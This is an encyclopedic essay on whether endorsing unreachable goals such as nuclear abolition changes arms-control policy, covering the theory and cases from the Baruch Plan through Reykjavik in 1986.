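# Stating unreachable goals in arms control and their effect on policy

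## What an unreachable goal is, and how stating one could change policy

An unreachable goal is an outcome that its endorser prefers but thinks cannot be achieved within any period for which governments make policy. The usual example is nuclear abolition, or zero, which would require every state to eliminate all its nuclear weapons. Since 1945 presidents, scientists, campaigners and retired generals have endorsed zero, and many of them did not expect to live to see it. Campaigners have also sought bans on other weapons when those bans at first looked hopeless, and since 2023 some have called for a halt to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual work. Whether any of these endorsements changed what governments did is disputed.

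The definition depends on what the endorser believed at the time, so a goal can count as unreachable and still be reached later if that belief proves wrong.

Bargaining demands, predictions and binding commitments can be worded much like unreachable goals. A negotiator who asks for a limit of 500 warheads, hoping to settle at 1,500, is making a bargaining demand and may not want 500. An analyst who expects zero warheads by 2100 is making a prediction and need not have any preference about the outcome. A government that signs a treaty makes a binding commitment, and other parties may then complain of a breach. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty is hard to classify because it obliges the parties to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith but sets no deadline. Politicians rarely announce that they do not expect to reach a goal, so historians usually have to infer their private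 expectations from memoirs, internal papers or the lack of any plan.

Disarmament means removing a class of weapons, or all weapons. Arms control means agreed limits on weapons that the parties keep, and its purpose is to make war less likely or less destructive. An arms controller may be content with two large arsenals if neither side could gain by striking first, while a disarmer would say that disarmament had not yet begun. Much of the politics concerns interim steps, which are limited measures, such as a warhead ceiling or a test ban, that a government presents as progress towards zero.

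### How a statement could help

The most obvious benefit of stating an unreachable goal is that it gives officials a direction. A foreign ministry has few staff and many possible proposals. If the minister has declared zero nuclear weapons as the goal, officials have a reason to prefer measures that would still be useful later in disarmament, such as methods for verifying that a warhead has been eliminated, over measures that only stabilise the present balance. Projects that different offices would have run separately become parts of one programme, which a successor can continue.

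Theorists of goal-setting have often objected that an unreachable goal doesn't help people choose means and is unreasonable to adopt. Edvardsson Björnberg (2008), in *Utopian Goals*, examined four such objections and cautiously defended setting such goals. One of her examples is Vision Zero, Sweden's policy of aiming for no deaths or serious injuries on its roads. But an unreachable goal is easier to defend in road safety than in arms control, because each death prevented is a gain whatever happens later, and safer driving in Sweden gives no rival state an advantage.

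Rhetorical entrapment works through embarrassment. A speaker publicly commits to a principle, perhaps without giving anything up. Later, when a decision is due, people who want action quote the principle back to the speaker, who must then act, explain the inconsistency, or look insincere to an audience whose opinion matters. The best-known study of the mechanism, *The Community Trap* (Schimmelfennig 2001), examines the European Union's expansion into Central and Eastern Europe. It argues that supporters of enlargement prevailed over opponents with a stronger bargaining position by "rhetorical action", the strategic use of arguments from norms that the members already professed. This is good evidence that such arguments can overcome bargaining power. It applies only partly to nuclear weapons, because EU membership was a reachable goal with a known procedure, and the reluctant governments were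 not risking their ultimate means of defence.

A stated goal may also encourage other states to cooperate. Governments without nuclear weapons accept inspections and restrictions that the nuclear powers escape, and they may accept them more readily if the nuclear powers say that the inequality is temporary. But both sides know that such a promise is easy to make and is therefore weak evidence of intent. Other governments may cooperate once on the basis of the promise, but after that they will probably want to see an interim step.

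The last way a stated goal could change policy is through domestic politics. Sociologists call it a radical flank effect when the presence of a more radical group raises or lowers support for moderates. For example, a limit on warheads can look moderate next to a demand to eliminate them. It also matters who states the goal. An elite appeal is a public statement of a goal by people whose office, record or expertise gives them authority, as when four former senior US officials called for a world free of nuclear weapons in a 2007 newspaper article. Such an appeal can win over a senator who would never follow a peace march, and the senator may then find a modest treaty easier to defend.

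A goal's distance can be useful, because governments that disagree about every next measure can often sign the same statement about the far future. In *The Politics of Aspiration* (2020), the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Michelle Jurkovich treat aspiration as a kind of politics distinct from both activism built on existing norms and the rational pursuit of interests. They say it involves lofty goals, change over time and an effort to transform the world by imagining it differently. Skilled politicians can use it to reach agreement and to mobilise people.

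### How it could do harm

That ease of agreement also makes aspirations easy to misuse. Finnemore and Jurkovich describe a "dark side", in which politicians use an aspiration to dodge accountability, postpone action or serve private ends. This is close to what political scientists call legitimation, the use of a stated goal to make existing practice acceptable without changing it. For example, a government criticized for its arsenal replies that it, too, wants zero weapons. Its critics get the statement they wanted, and the debate moves on while the arsenal remains. While it is happening, legitimation is hard to tell from slow progress because governments make the same speeches in both cases.

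Actors can also lose credibility. Scherzinger (2022), in *‘Acting under Chapter 7’*, proposed the term "rhetorical hollowing" as the opposite of entrapment. In hollowing, invoking a norm fails to advance actors' interests or make them more believable. He ran automated text analysis on the UN Security Council's record on authorising force between 1995 and 2017 and found some associations consistent with entrapment and others consistent with hollowing. The work is exploratory and the associations do not establish cause, but it counts against assuming that strong public language generally binds the people who use it.

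Pursuing an unreachable goal can also take effort away from achievable ones, a less dramatic harm and probably a common one. Diplomats, campaign staff and a president's political capital are all limited, so a year spent drafting a plan for zero nuclear weapons can't also be spent on a test ban. The loss is real only if the test ban was achievable, which advocates of interim steps tend to assume.

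Stating an unreachable goal can cause backlash by making people fear where smaller steps will lead. Opponents who would have ignored a warhead ceiling may organise against it once they believe it is the first stage of something larger. Allies who rely on another country's nuclear weapons for their defence may ask for reassurance or start to consider weapons of their own. This is the radical flank effect in reverse, with the moderate proposal losing support because people associate it with the radical one.

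Stating an unreachable goal can also force a leader to concede more for an interim step, even if it doesn't block the step. Suppose a president needs the votes of sceptical legislators to ratify a modest treaty. If they think he wants zero, they have a reason to demand safeguards first, such as money for new weapons. A foreign rival may also hold out for more, reasoning that a leader who has staked his reputation on progress will concede more for the next agreement than one who has not. The treaty may still pass, so a historian who counts only treaties will record a success and miss the concessions.

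### Adding up the gains and losses

These effects can go into one sum:

*net value = (change in the chance of the goal × value of the goal) + (change in the chance of each interim step × value of that step) − costs*

The downsides here include staff time, concessions and damage to the speaker's credibility. If an interim step makes the goal more likely, that benefit belongs in the first term. The step's own value covers only the good it would do if nothing followed it.

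The figures below are invented only to show the arithmetic. Zero is worth 1,000 units, and the statement raises its chance from 0.2% to 0.3%. A warhead ceiling is worth 50 units and starts with a 30% chance. A test ban is worth 20 units, and its chance drops from 50% to 45% because the statement alarms a few legislators. The two scenarios differ only in how the people who decide on the ceiling take the statement.

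| | Value | Change in chance if they welcome it | Contribution | Change in chance if they fear it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1,000 | +0.1 points | +1 | +0.1 points | +1 |
| Warhead ceiling | 50 | +10 points | +5 | −10 points | −5 |
| Test ban | 20 | −5 points | −1 | −5 points | −1 |
| Costs | | | −2 | | −2 |
| Net value | | | **+3** | | **−7** |

The goal adds one unit in both scenarios, so the ceiling determines whether the total is positive or negative. For the goal alone to offset the loss in the second scenario, stating it would have to raise the chance of reaching zero by 0.8 points instead of 0.1.

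Giving zero a value above 1,000 would not by itself change the result, though an abolitionist will say that 1,000 is far too low for something that might prevent the destruction of whole countries. If zero is valuable because it would end the risk of nuclear war, then a ceiling that removes a twentieth of that risk is worth a twentieth as much, however large the total. Even if every value were a million times larger, the ceiling would still contribute five times as much as the goal. The result would change for someone who believes that interim steps barely reduce the risk. If the ceiling removed one part in two hundred, its contribution would fall to 0.5 and the goal would outweigh it. People who disagree about whether to state a remote goal are often disagreeing about how much of the risk interim steps remove. They are also relying on a change of a tenth of a point that nobody can measure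 and whose direction is a guess.

### When a step towards the goal makes things worse

The sum requires the value of an interim step to be established separately, because a step that lies nearer the goal is not always better. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in 1956, in what they called the general theory of second best. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) reproduces Lancaster's later recollection that the idea came from policy problems where the true optimum, such as universal free trade, "was accepted as unattainable".

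Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, sets out the mathematics. Let *F* measure social welfare as a function of the quantities of *n* goods, and let *G* = 0 express the limits on producing them together. Write *F*₁ for the extra welfare from a little more of good 1, and *G*₁ for its effect on the production limit. At the best attainable allocation, for every good *i*,

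*Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ*

In words, the rate at which consumers would swap good *i* for good *n* with no loss of welfare equals the rate at which producers can turn one into the other. Suppose that some obstacle, for example a monopoly that can't be removed, prevents one pair of goods from meeting this condition, so that *F₁/Fₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ* with *k* different from 1. Maximising welfare under this added constraint introduces a correction factor into the condition for each remaining pair, and that factor equals 1 only in special cases. Lipsey and Lancaster therefore conclude that the other optimum conditions, though still attainable, "are, in general, no longer desirable".

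Lancaster's own example was an economy with one competitive sector, one monopoly that nobody can change and one regulated monopoly. The textbook ideal is to price everything at the cost of producing one more unit. Because the first monopoly's price is stuck above that cost, the regulator should generally set the second monopoly's price above that cost too. Wiens also borrows a more everyday example from Amartya Sen, in which someone who likes red wine best may still choose pure white over a blend, although the blend is closer to red.

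In *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, the political philosopher Gerald Gaus (2018) applies a similar idea to whole societies. He imagines a society with four areas of decision, including public goods and incomes, each of which it can run by market, bureaucracy or democratic vote, giving 81 possible arrangements. Society now scores 50 for justice, and a democratic socialist's ideal scores 100. Putting public goods to a vote brings the institutions closer to the ideal, but the score drops to 40 because the wealthy may capture the vote while incomes still depend on the market. Handing incomes to a bureaucracy moves the institutions away from the ideal but raises the score to 60. Gaus calls this dilemma between making society more just now and moving toward the ideal "The Choice", and argues that it becomes almost certain to arise as the number of institutions and the links between them grow. He adds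 that people know little about arrangements very unlike their own, so their view of the ideal may change as they get closer to it.

In a nuclear version, two rivals might each cut their forces from 1,000 warheads, many of them on hidden submarines, to 20 at known bases. Both would be closer to zero, but each could now hope to destroy the other's entire force in one attack, and in a crisis each would know that the other was thinking the same. A sincere abolitionist could therefore oppose the cut. American and Russian reductions have stopped far above 20 warheads, so the example applies more to the final cuts before zero than to anything governments have yet tried.

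None of this is an argument against ideals as such. Wiens stresses that the theorem holds only under specific conditions, and that some obstacles to an ideal call for just the adjustments one would expect. In an earlier article, *Assessing ideal theories* (2016), he denied that second best defeats the general view that reform should aim at an ideal, but held that it obliges idealists to do causal and comparative analysis. For arms control, this means showing that a proposed step would reduce danger even if no further step followed. A leader can endorse zero and still choose each measure on that basis, but the endorsement does harm when it replaces the analysis.

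### Why cause is hard to establish

Even if stating a goal could change policy, it is hard to show that it did, because we can't observe what would have happened without the statement. Writers also tend to choose cases by outcome. Admirers remember the appeal that came before a treaty, critics remember the grand proposal that collapsed, and hardly anyone studies the dozens of appeals after which nothing happened. A sample chosen this way would show strong effects even if there were none.

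Timing can also make a stated goal seem more influential than it was. Leaders often endorse a goal only after political conditions have changed enough to make it safe. If better relations between two rivals lead first to a speech and then to a treaty, the speech will seem to have caused the treaty. Where a state gave up a weapons programme, American military and economic pressure may explain the decision just as well as any disarmament pledge does. Participants' own accounts need some care, since people who make speeches tend to believe that speeches affect policy.

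The following questions help to separate influence from coincidence in a particular case:

1. What exactly did the speaker endorse, and does any evidence show that he or she thought it out of reach?
2. Which policies changed afterwards, and had officials begun to change them before the statement?
3. Did the people who took the decision cite the statement in minutes, votes, budgets or testimony from the time?
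4. What happened in a comparable country, period or class of weapons where nobody made such a statement?
5. Would a new government, a shift in the rivalry, cost or technology have led to the same result anyway?
6. Which measures did the statement delay or make more expensive, and who used it as an excuse to do nothing?

Few cases will have good evidence on all six. If decision-makers invoked the statement in records from the time and the rival explanations are weak, the case for influence is fairly strong. A treaty or a failure that merely came later is weak evidence.

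## Proposals for total disarmament, 1946 to 1963

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946 the UN General Assembly set up a twelve-member Atomic Energy Commission and asked it for proposals to eliminate atomic weapons from national armaments. Only the United States then had any. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led the work on an American position, and a board of consultants under David Lilienthal, chairman of the Tennessee Valley Authority, produced the technical design. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, traces what became of the design.

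The consultants doubted that inspectors alone could police a ban, because most of the steps towards peaceful atomic energy are also steps towards a bomb. Their report of March 1946, known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, therefore proposed that an international authority own and run every dangerous activity and leave only the safe ones to national governments. This would also simplify inspection, because any such plant run by anyone else would be a breach, whatever its stated purpose. The plan relied on early warning for security. The board estimated that a government seizing one of the authority's plants would need about a year to build enough bombs to pose a serious threat, and other states could go to war with it in the meantime. Lilienthal conceded that this was only a warning device, but he and Acheson thought absolute security unattainable.

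President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American position. Baruch wanted to go further and propose abolishing all weapons. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, told him this would be "a serious mistake". Baruch then insisted on swift punishment for any state that broke the atomic agreement, with no great power able to veto it in the UN Security Council. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed adding sanctions. Wu suggests that the punishment clause may have compensated Baruch for the loss of his larger plan. If so, his hope of total disarmament made a narrower agreement harder to reach.

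In his speech of 14 June, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once a control system was working and states had agreed on penalties. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed roughly the reverse order. States would first outlaw atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, while a committee studied how to secure compliance. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its uranium deposits to international surveys while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would give up its monopoly before anyone could check whether another country was secretly building a bomb.

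Moscow valued the veto because it could expect to lose almost any vote. At the end of December, ten members of the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto, did not adopt the plan. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

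### Whether either side wanted agreement

Soviet evidence suggests fairly clearly that Stalin would not have given up the bomb. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build one. In *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, the historian David Holloway examines cables from late 1946 between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. The cables show that both men followed the UN talks closely, but Holloway does not take this as a sign that they thought agreement possible or desirable. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. His recollection is late, but it fits the crash programme.

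The cables also contain a small case of rhetorical entrapment. In October 1946 Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation, warned that his side looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The Americans were making the same criticism in public. In November Molotov proposed adding permanent international control and inspection to the Soviet position, and Stalin agreed. The criticism changed what the Soviet Union proposed at the UN, but the Soviet bomb programme continued.

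American intentions are harder to establish because officials wanted different things. Baruch seems to have meant what he said, but Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that by mid-1946 the administration had given up whatever hope it had of international control. They call the failure overdetermined, citing conflicting interests around the world and mistrust that had been growing since early 1945. A softer line on the veto would therefore probably not have produced a treaty, though it might have tested Soviet intentions. According to Wu, Bernhard Bechhoefer, a historian of the negotiations, thought the Americans missed a chance to test them in 1947, when a Soviet amendment would have let the control body make some decisions by majority vote.

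### General and complete disarmament

In a speech to the General Assembly on 18 September 1959, Khrushchev proposed that every state disband its armed forces within four years and keep only lightly armed police or militia. Diplomats called this general and complete disarmament. His plan began with troop cuts and left nuclear weapons to the last of three stages, and it contained little about inspection. He also listed smaller measures he would accept in the meantime, including a nuclear-free zone in central Europe.

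Two months later the Assembly unanimously endorsed the goal in a resolution that all 82 member states sponsored. Ten governments began negotiating in March 1960, and the Soviet side had walked out by the end of June.

The Kennedy administration revived the talks in 1961. John McCloy, who had worked on the 1946 plan, negotiated for the United States, and Valerian Zorin for the Soviet Union. On 20 September they published a joint statement of principles, which the London Nuclear Warfare Tribunal's *McCloy-Zorin Accords* (1961) reprints. The statement called for a programme to make disarmament general and complete and ensure that war was "no longer an instrument" for settling disputes between states. States would keep only the non-nuclear forces they needed for internal order, and would supply troops for a UN peace force.

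McCloy and Zorin left out a sentence from the American draft saying that inspectors should verify the weapons each side kept as well as the ones it destroyed. Suppose a government declares 100 missiles and destroys 30 in front of inspectors. If they see only the destruction, they can't tell whether 70 missiles remain or 170, but letting them search for the rest would show the other side where to aim. In July 1961 Khrushchev had told McCloy that each stage should have its own monitoring, and that full monitoring before disarmament would be nothing but intelligence work. According to the Soviet record, Digital Archive's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961), he also ruled out inspectors at missile sites for as long as the United States kept bases abroad. He had a weakness to hide, since American intelligence concluded that September that the Soviet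 Union had no more than about 25 intercontinental missile launchers, far fewer than Washington had feared.

In 1962 the United States offered a compromise. Each country would divide its territory into zones, and more zones would be chosen for inspection as disarmament advanced. The Soviet Union refused this offer too.

The Americans dropped the sentence from the joint statement after McCloy and Dean advised Washington, in *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, that Zorin had accepted everything else and a refusal would look like a pretext to avoid agreement. Agreeing would also break the Soviet "monopoly on general and complete disarmament". They proposed restating the American position in a separate letter and telling the press that disarmament was not imminent. Dean Rusk, the Secretary of State, thought he could accept the text but stressed that it was neither a disarmament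 agreement nor a plan. The United States thus endorsed a goal that it did not expect to reach soon. As in 1946, fear of looking insincere led to a change in wording but had no effect on weapons.

### Proposals designed to be refused

The political scientists John Spanier and Joseph Nogee described these negotiations as gamesmanship in *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962). In their account, a government offers a plan with wide public appeal but includes at least one term, the "joker", that it knows the other side can't accept. By refusing, the other side appears to oppose disarmament.

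The Soviet proposal of 1946 fits this well if Gromyko was right about what Stalin knew. It is less clear whether Baruch's veto clause does. Time's report from that summer, *Faces to the Sun*, says that delegates privately criticised the clause as "unrealistic". The Americans had reason to understand the objection, because they had insisted on a veto themselves when the UN Charter was negotiated. Congress would not have let foreigners order American troops to war. But Wu's account suggests that Baruch acted more from conviction than cunning. He wanted an agreement with punishments for cheats, and seems not to have cared enough whether anyone would sign it.

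A government that counts on the other side refusing its proposals is in trouble if they are accepted, and something close to this happened in 1955. In May the Soviet Union accepted much of a British and French plan, including limits on troop numbers that Washington had supported. In July President Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, under which each superpower could fly over the other's territory to check that it was not preparing for war. In September his negotiator, Harold Stassen, placed a reservation on all earlier American positions. He made the serious argument that no known method of inspection could find hidden nuclear stocks. Even so, the episode supports Spanier and Nogee, since the Americans backed away from their own terms soon after Moscow moved towards accepting them.

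The 1961 principles are evidence against the strict version of the argument. McCloy removed the term that the Soviet Union could not accept, and the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, September 14, between McCloy and Zorin* (1961) records him pointing out that his draft preamble closely followed Soviet wording. Propaganda also mattered here, but as a reason to agree.

Self-interest explains much of the pattern without any joker. The encyclopedia essay *Arms Control* observes that Russian leaders, usually behind in military technology, often called for bans on new weapons or on weapons they did not yet have, while American diplomats often wanted to freeze a balance that favoured them. For example, the Soviet draft of 1962 would have destroyed every missile and bomber and closed all foreign bases in the first stage, which would have made the larger Soviet army count for more. The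 American draft of the same year would have cut major weapons by 30 percent across the board, which would have preserved the American lead. Each side could sincerely prefer its own plan and still be sure that the other would refuse it. Spanier and Nogee were right that the proposals served as propaganda, but there is good evidence of deliberate sabotage only in some cases.

Alva Myrdal, who negotiated for Sweden in Geneva in the 1960s, went further in *The Game of Disarmament* (1976). She held that the two superpowers were playing a cynical game together against the rest of the world, and that their talk of disarmament made the arms race look respectable. The 1961 telegram gives this charge some support, since the Americans valued the joint statement partly for how it would look. Digital Archive's *Record of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961) points the other way.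 It records Khrushchev saying in private that Eisenhower had sincerely wanted disarmament but had not taken the other country's interests into account. In the same conversation, Khrushchev mentioned that his scientists wanted to test a 100-megaton bomb.

### Arms control as an alternative

While diplomats debated total disarmament, a group of academics argued that it was the wrong aim. Two books published in 1961 set out the case: *Strategy and Arms Control*, by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, and *The Control of the Arms Race*, by Hedley Bull, an Australian scholar of international relations.

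Schelling and Halperin began from the fact that enemies share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants. They wanted arms control to make war less likely, less destructive and less costly to prepare for. Having fewer weapons might or might not serve these purposes. Moving bombs from exposed airfields to submarines, for example, may do more to prevent a war than cutting their number by half. In their view, a measure that added weapons could still count as arms control. Nor did it have to be a treaty, because each side can show restraint if it expects the other to do the same.

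They also argued that verification has to be nearly perfect if a treaty bans all missiles, but can be much looser if it allows many. A government that hides 20 missiles from a treaty allowing 500 gains very little, but if the treaty allows none, the same 20 missiles make it the only nuclear power. In a 1962 article, Schelling added that deterrence would survive total disarmament, because states would still know how to make bombs and could race to rebuild them.

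Bull's objection was more political. He argued that states arm because they have conflicts and no higher authority to protect them, so a plan that removes the weapons without settling the conflicts ignores the harder problem. He also doubted that disarmament could ever be total, since people will always be able to organise violence and governments need some force to keep order.

The obvious objection to arms control is that it accepts the continued existence of the weapons. If deterrence fails even once in a century, the arsenals that arms control preserved will kill millions of people. Schelling and Halperin could answer only that the proposals for total disarmament were no closer to removing that danger, and in 1961 fifteen years of failed talks supported their answer.

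### The agency, the test ban and the surviving words

Six days after the McCloy-Zorin statement, Kennedy signed the law creating the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which gave the United States a permanent arms control staff. The law named a world free from "the scourge of war" as an ultimate goal, but it barred the agency from committing the country to disarm without a treaty or further legislation. The goal probably helped to justify the agency but was not the main cause of its creation. Kennedy had proposed an arms control research institute as a senator in 1960, and McCloy was already promoting the agency bill before the principles in the statement existed. McCloy told Khrushchev that members of Congress were asking why they should create such a body while the Soviet Union threatened Berlin.

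The test ban is the more important case. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) classes this moratorium as a partial success that then failed. In June 1961 the Soviet government proposed settling the test ban together with general and complete disarmament, which would have made a modest measure depend on one that nobody could negotiate. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, less than three weeks before the joint statement of principles.

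Progress came when the negotiators separated the test ban from general disarmament and then narrowed the ban. They could not agree on inspections for underground tests, so the treaty covered only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each country could detect these from outside the other's territory, which made inspectors unnecessary. American, British and Soviet delegations completed the treaty in under two weeks in Moscow in July 1963, away from the larger disarmament conference. The Cuban missile crisis and public alarm about radioactive fallout explain the timing better than the disarmament plans do. In *What History Can Teach*, Cameron (2020) suggests another motive for Cold War arms control in general, which is that the superpowers used it to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The ban on atmospheric testing is consistent with this motive, since it made it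 harder for any state that signed to develop a first bomb. Kennedy promised an active programme of underground tests to win over the Senate, so the treaty moved testing below ground rather than ending it.

Proposals for total disarmament more plausibly helped produce the hotline, the direct link between Washington and Moscow that the two governments agreed to in June 1963. The first stage of the American disarmament plan of April 1962 included rapid communication between heads of government, and negotiators later settled that item separately. The plan had at least kept a conference in session where officials could pick out something achievable. But they had to abandon the plan's sequence to do so, and a conference on arms control alone could have served the same purpose.

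The phrase "general and complete disarmament" outlasted the negotiations. The test ban treaty's preamble calls such disarmament the parties' "principal aim", although the three governments had just set that aim aside to get the treaty. The phrase also appears in Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and in the preambles of the conventions banning biological and chemical weapons.

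## Reagan, Gorbachev and the elimination of missiles, 1981 to 1991

### The zero option

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began to replace the ageing nuclear missiles it aimed at Western Europe with the SS-20, which was mobile and carried three warheads. The NATO governments responded in 1979 by agreeing to base 572 American Pershing II ballistic missiles and cruise missiles in Western Europe. In the same decision they backed American efforts to negotiate limits on such weapons. Hundreds of thousands of Europeans marched against the new missiles.

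President Reagan inherited this plan. In a speech to the National Press Club on 18 November 1981, *Arms Reduction and Nuclear Weapons*, he offered to cancel the 572 missiles if the Soviet Union dismantled all its SS-20s and the older SS-4s and SS-5s, a proposal that became known as the zero option. Many arms control experts called it unrealistic and suspected it was propaganda, because the Soviet Union would have to scrap missiles it had already deployed while the United States gave up missiles it had not yet installed.

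Some of the Americans behind the zero option seem to have expected a refusal too. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who did most to promote it, had little faith in arms control. Andrei Grachev, later Gorbachev's spokesman, believed that the American drafters valued the offer mainly as a strong negotiating position and as propaganda. For them it resembled the "joker" that Spanier and Nogee had described twenty years earlier, except that the unacceptable term was the whole proposal.

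Reagan himself probably wanted the Soviet government to accept his proposal to eliminate intermediate-range missiles. In the Reagan Library's *Remarks in an Interview With Six Journalists* (1983), he insisted that he had promised from the start to negotiate in good faith on any legitimate proposal. Under pressure from European allies, he had by then also suggested an interim deal that would leave each side some missiles. The Soviet government accepted neither proposal, and its negotiators walked out of the Geneva talks when the first Pershing IIs arrived in late 1983.

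### Gorbachev's plan and the General Staff

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985, and on 15 January 1986 he announced a plan to rid the world of nuclear weapons by 2000. In its first stage, the superpowers would halve their strategic (long-range) weapons that could reach each other's territory and eliminate their medium-range missiles in Europe. From 1990, Britain, France and China would freeze their forces, and all the nuclear powers would scrap their short-range weapons and stop testing. They would eliminate their remaining weapons between 1995 and 2000. The plan also called for a ban on weapons in space, which would have crippled the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop defences against ballistic missiles.

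Soviet officers wrote the 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons, with little involvement from Gorbachev's reformers. Savranskaya and Blanton, in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF*, trace it to Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, who had a few experts start work in secret in the spring of 1985. Georgy Kornienko, a senior diplomat, supported them. They had a draft by midsummer but held it back until Gorbachev had met Reagan in Geneva that November. General Nikolai Chervov then took it to Gorbachev, who was on holiday in Crimea. Gorbachev was enthusiastic and presented it to the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, in early January.

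Several Soviet participants later suggested that the officers backed abolition because they expected the Americans to refuse it. According to Grachev, the drafters saw almost no chance of acceptance but thought the proposal would strengthen their negotiating position and win propaganda points. General Viktor Starodubov, an arms control expert, recalled Akhromeyev's reasoning that if the Americans did accept, the Soviet Union could fully use its advantage in conventional weapons. Anatoly Chernyaev, one of Gorbachev's closest aides, concluded in his memoirs that the plan had been mainly military propaganda.

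All three accounts have weaknesses. Grachev did not draft the plan. Starodubov, who titled his 2007 memoir *From Disarmament to Capitulation*, saw Gorbachev's diplomacy as capitulation and so had a reason to make the army's part in it look shrewd. Chernyaev's account differs from his diary, where he wrote on 18 January 1986 that Gorbachev seemed to have decided to end the arms race at any cost. Historians still can't check any of the accounts against the General Staff's archives.

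The officers also had a military reason to want nuclear weapons out of Europe. Soviet war plans assumed that the army would advance 150 kilometres a day. Staff studies in 1968 and 1972 found that on a nuclear battlefield it could not advance even 50, and that most of the soldiers would die of radiation poisoning. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, counts Akhromeyev and Kornienko among the officials who supported arms reductions before Gorbachev came to power.

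The drafters therefore probably expected a refusal, but they also had another reason to back the plan. If Starodubov quoted Akhromeyev correctly, acceptance would have suited the General Staff as well. Grachev adds that Gorbachev "trapped" his own military by adopting its plan, since officers who had proposed abolition could hardly object to deep cuts, which would make this a case of rhetorical entrapment within a single government.

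Gorbachev's announcement put Reagan in a similar position, because Reagan himself had often called for a world without nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive (2016), a research institute in Washington, has published declassified papers from the American debate that followed. Caspar Weinberger, the Defense Secretary, did not want to make a new offer. Perle called a world without nuclear weapons a "total delusion" and opposed even holding a top-level meeting, fearing that the president would order officials to work out how to achieve it. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, wanted to answer with an American plan. Reagan wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down".

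But the pressure affected Reagan's words more than his negotiating position. His reply of 22 February welcomed the goal and offered to eliminate medium-range missiles worldwide by the end of 1989. He assured allies that nuclear deterrence had to remain fully effective until other conditions were met, such as a better balance of conventional forces. His government told its negotiators in Geneva to reject talks on the later stages of Gorbachev's plan. Soviet officials resented American claims that their plan was propaganda, and they dismissed the American offer as propaganda too, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Get New U.S. Arms Plan, Call It Propaganda*.

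### Reykjavik

In September 1986 Gorbachev proposed a quick meeting in Iceland or London. American officials expected to use it to prepare for a later summit and hoped at best to agree on a ceiling between 5,500 and 6,400 ballistic missile warheads. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) shows that Gorbachev was meanwhile telling his staff to prepare a breakthrough, with the abolition plan as the ultimate aim.

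The leaders met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons and eliminate medium-range missiles in Europe, and he no longer asked to count British and French weapons. In return he wanted both countries to promise to stay for ten years in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the 1972 agreement that limited missile defences. Experts worked through the night and agreed that each side could have 6,000 strategic warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. The leaders then agreed to keep only 100 medium-range warheads each, all outside Europe.

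On the last afternoon they exchanged texts on what should follow. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1986) records both, and they were close.

| | Final American text | Soviet text |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 1991 | Halve strategic weapons | Halve strategic weapons |
| By the end of 1996 | Eliminate all ballistic missiles | Eliminate all strategic weapons, including bombers |
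| ABM Treaty | No withdrawal for ten years | No withdrawal for ten years |
| Testing of defences | Whatever the treaty permits | No testing of space-based parts outside laboratories |
| After ten years | Either side may deploy defences unless both agree otherwise | The two sides negotiate a solution |

The American text would have left bombers and cruise missiles in place, and the United States was stronger in both. When Gorbachev objected, Reagan said he would be fine with eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev replied that they could do that, and Shultz said, "Let's do it."

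Edward Rowny, who advised Reagan on arms control, later denied that this was an agreement to abolish all nuclear weapons in ten years. In the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he said that Reagan had accepted a 1996 deadline only for ballistic missiles and regarded complete abolition as an eventual goal. The American record leaves some room for this reading, but in the Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), Reagan says that all nuclear weapons would be eliminated by the end of the ten-year period. The Soviet version seems more likely because Reagan had been discussing a ten-year timetable all afternoon.

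The talks broke down over the word "laboratory". Gorbachev would not sign unless the text confined tests of space-based defences to laboratories, and Reagan would not accept this limit on SDI. Gorbachev objected that a defence becomes more valuable as arsenals shrink, so a country that had one halfway through disarmament might be tempted to attack. For example, a shield that could stop 1,000 warheads would matter little against 10,000 but would stop nearly all of 1,100. Reagan wanted a defence for after the last missile was gone, to protect everyone against a "madman" who built new ones. He compared it to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons, and he offered to share the technology. The United States would not share even its milking machines, so Gorbachev did not believe it would share a missile defence.

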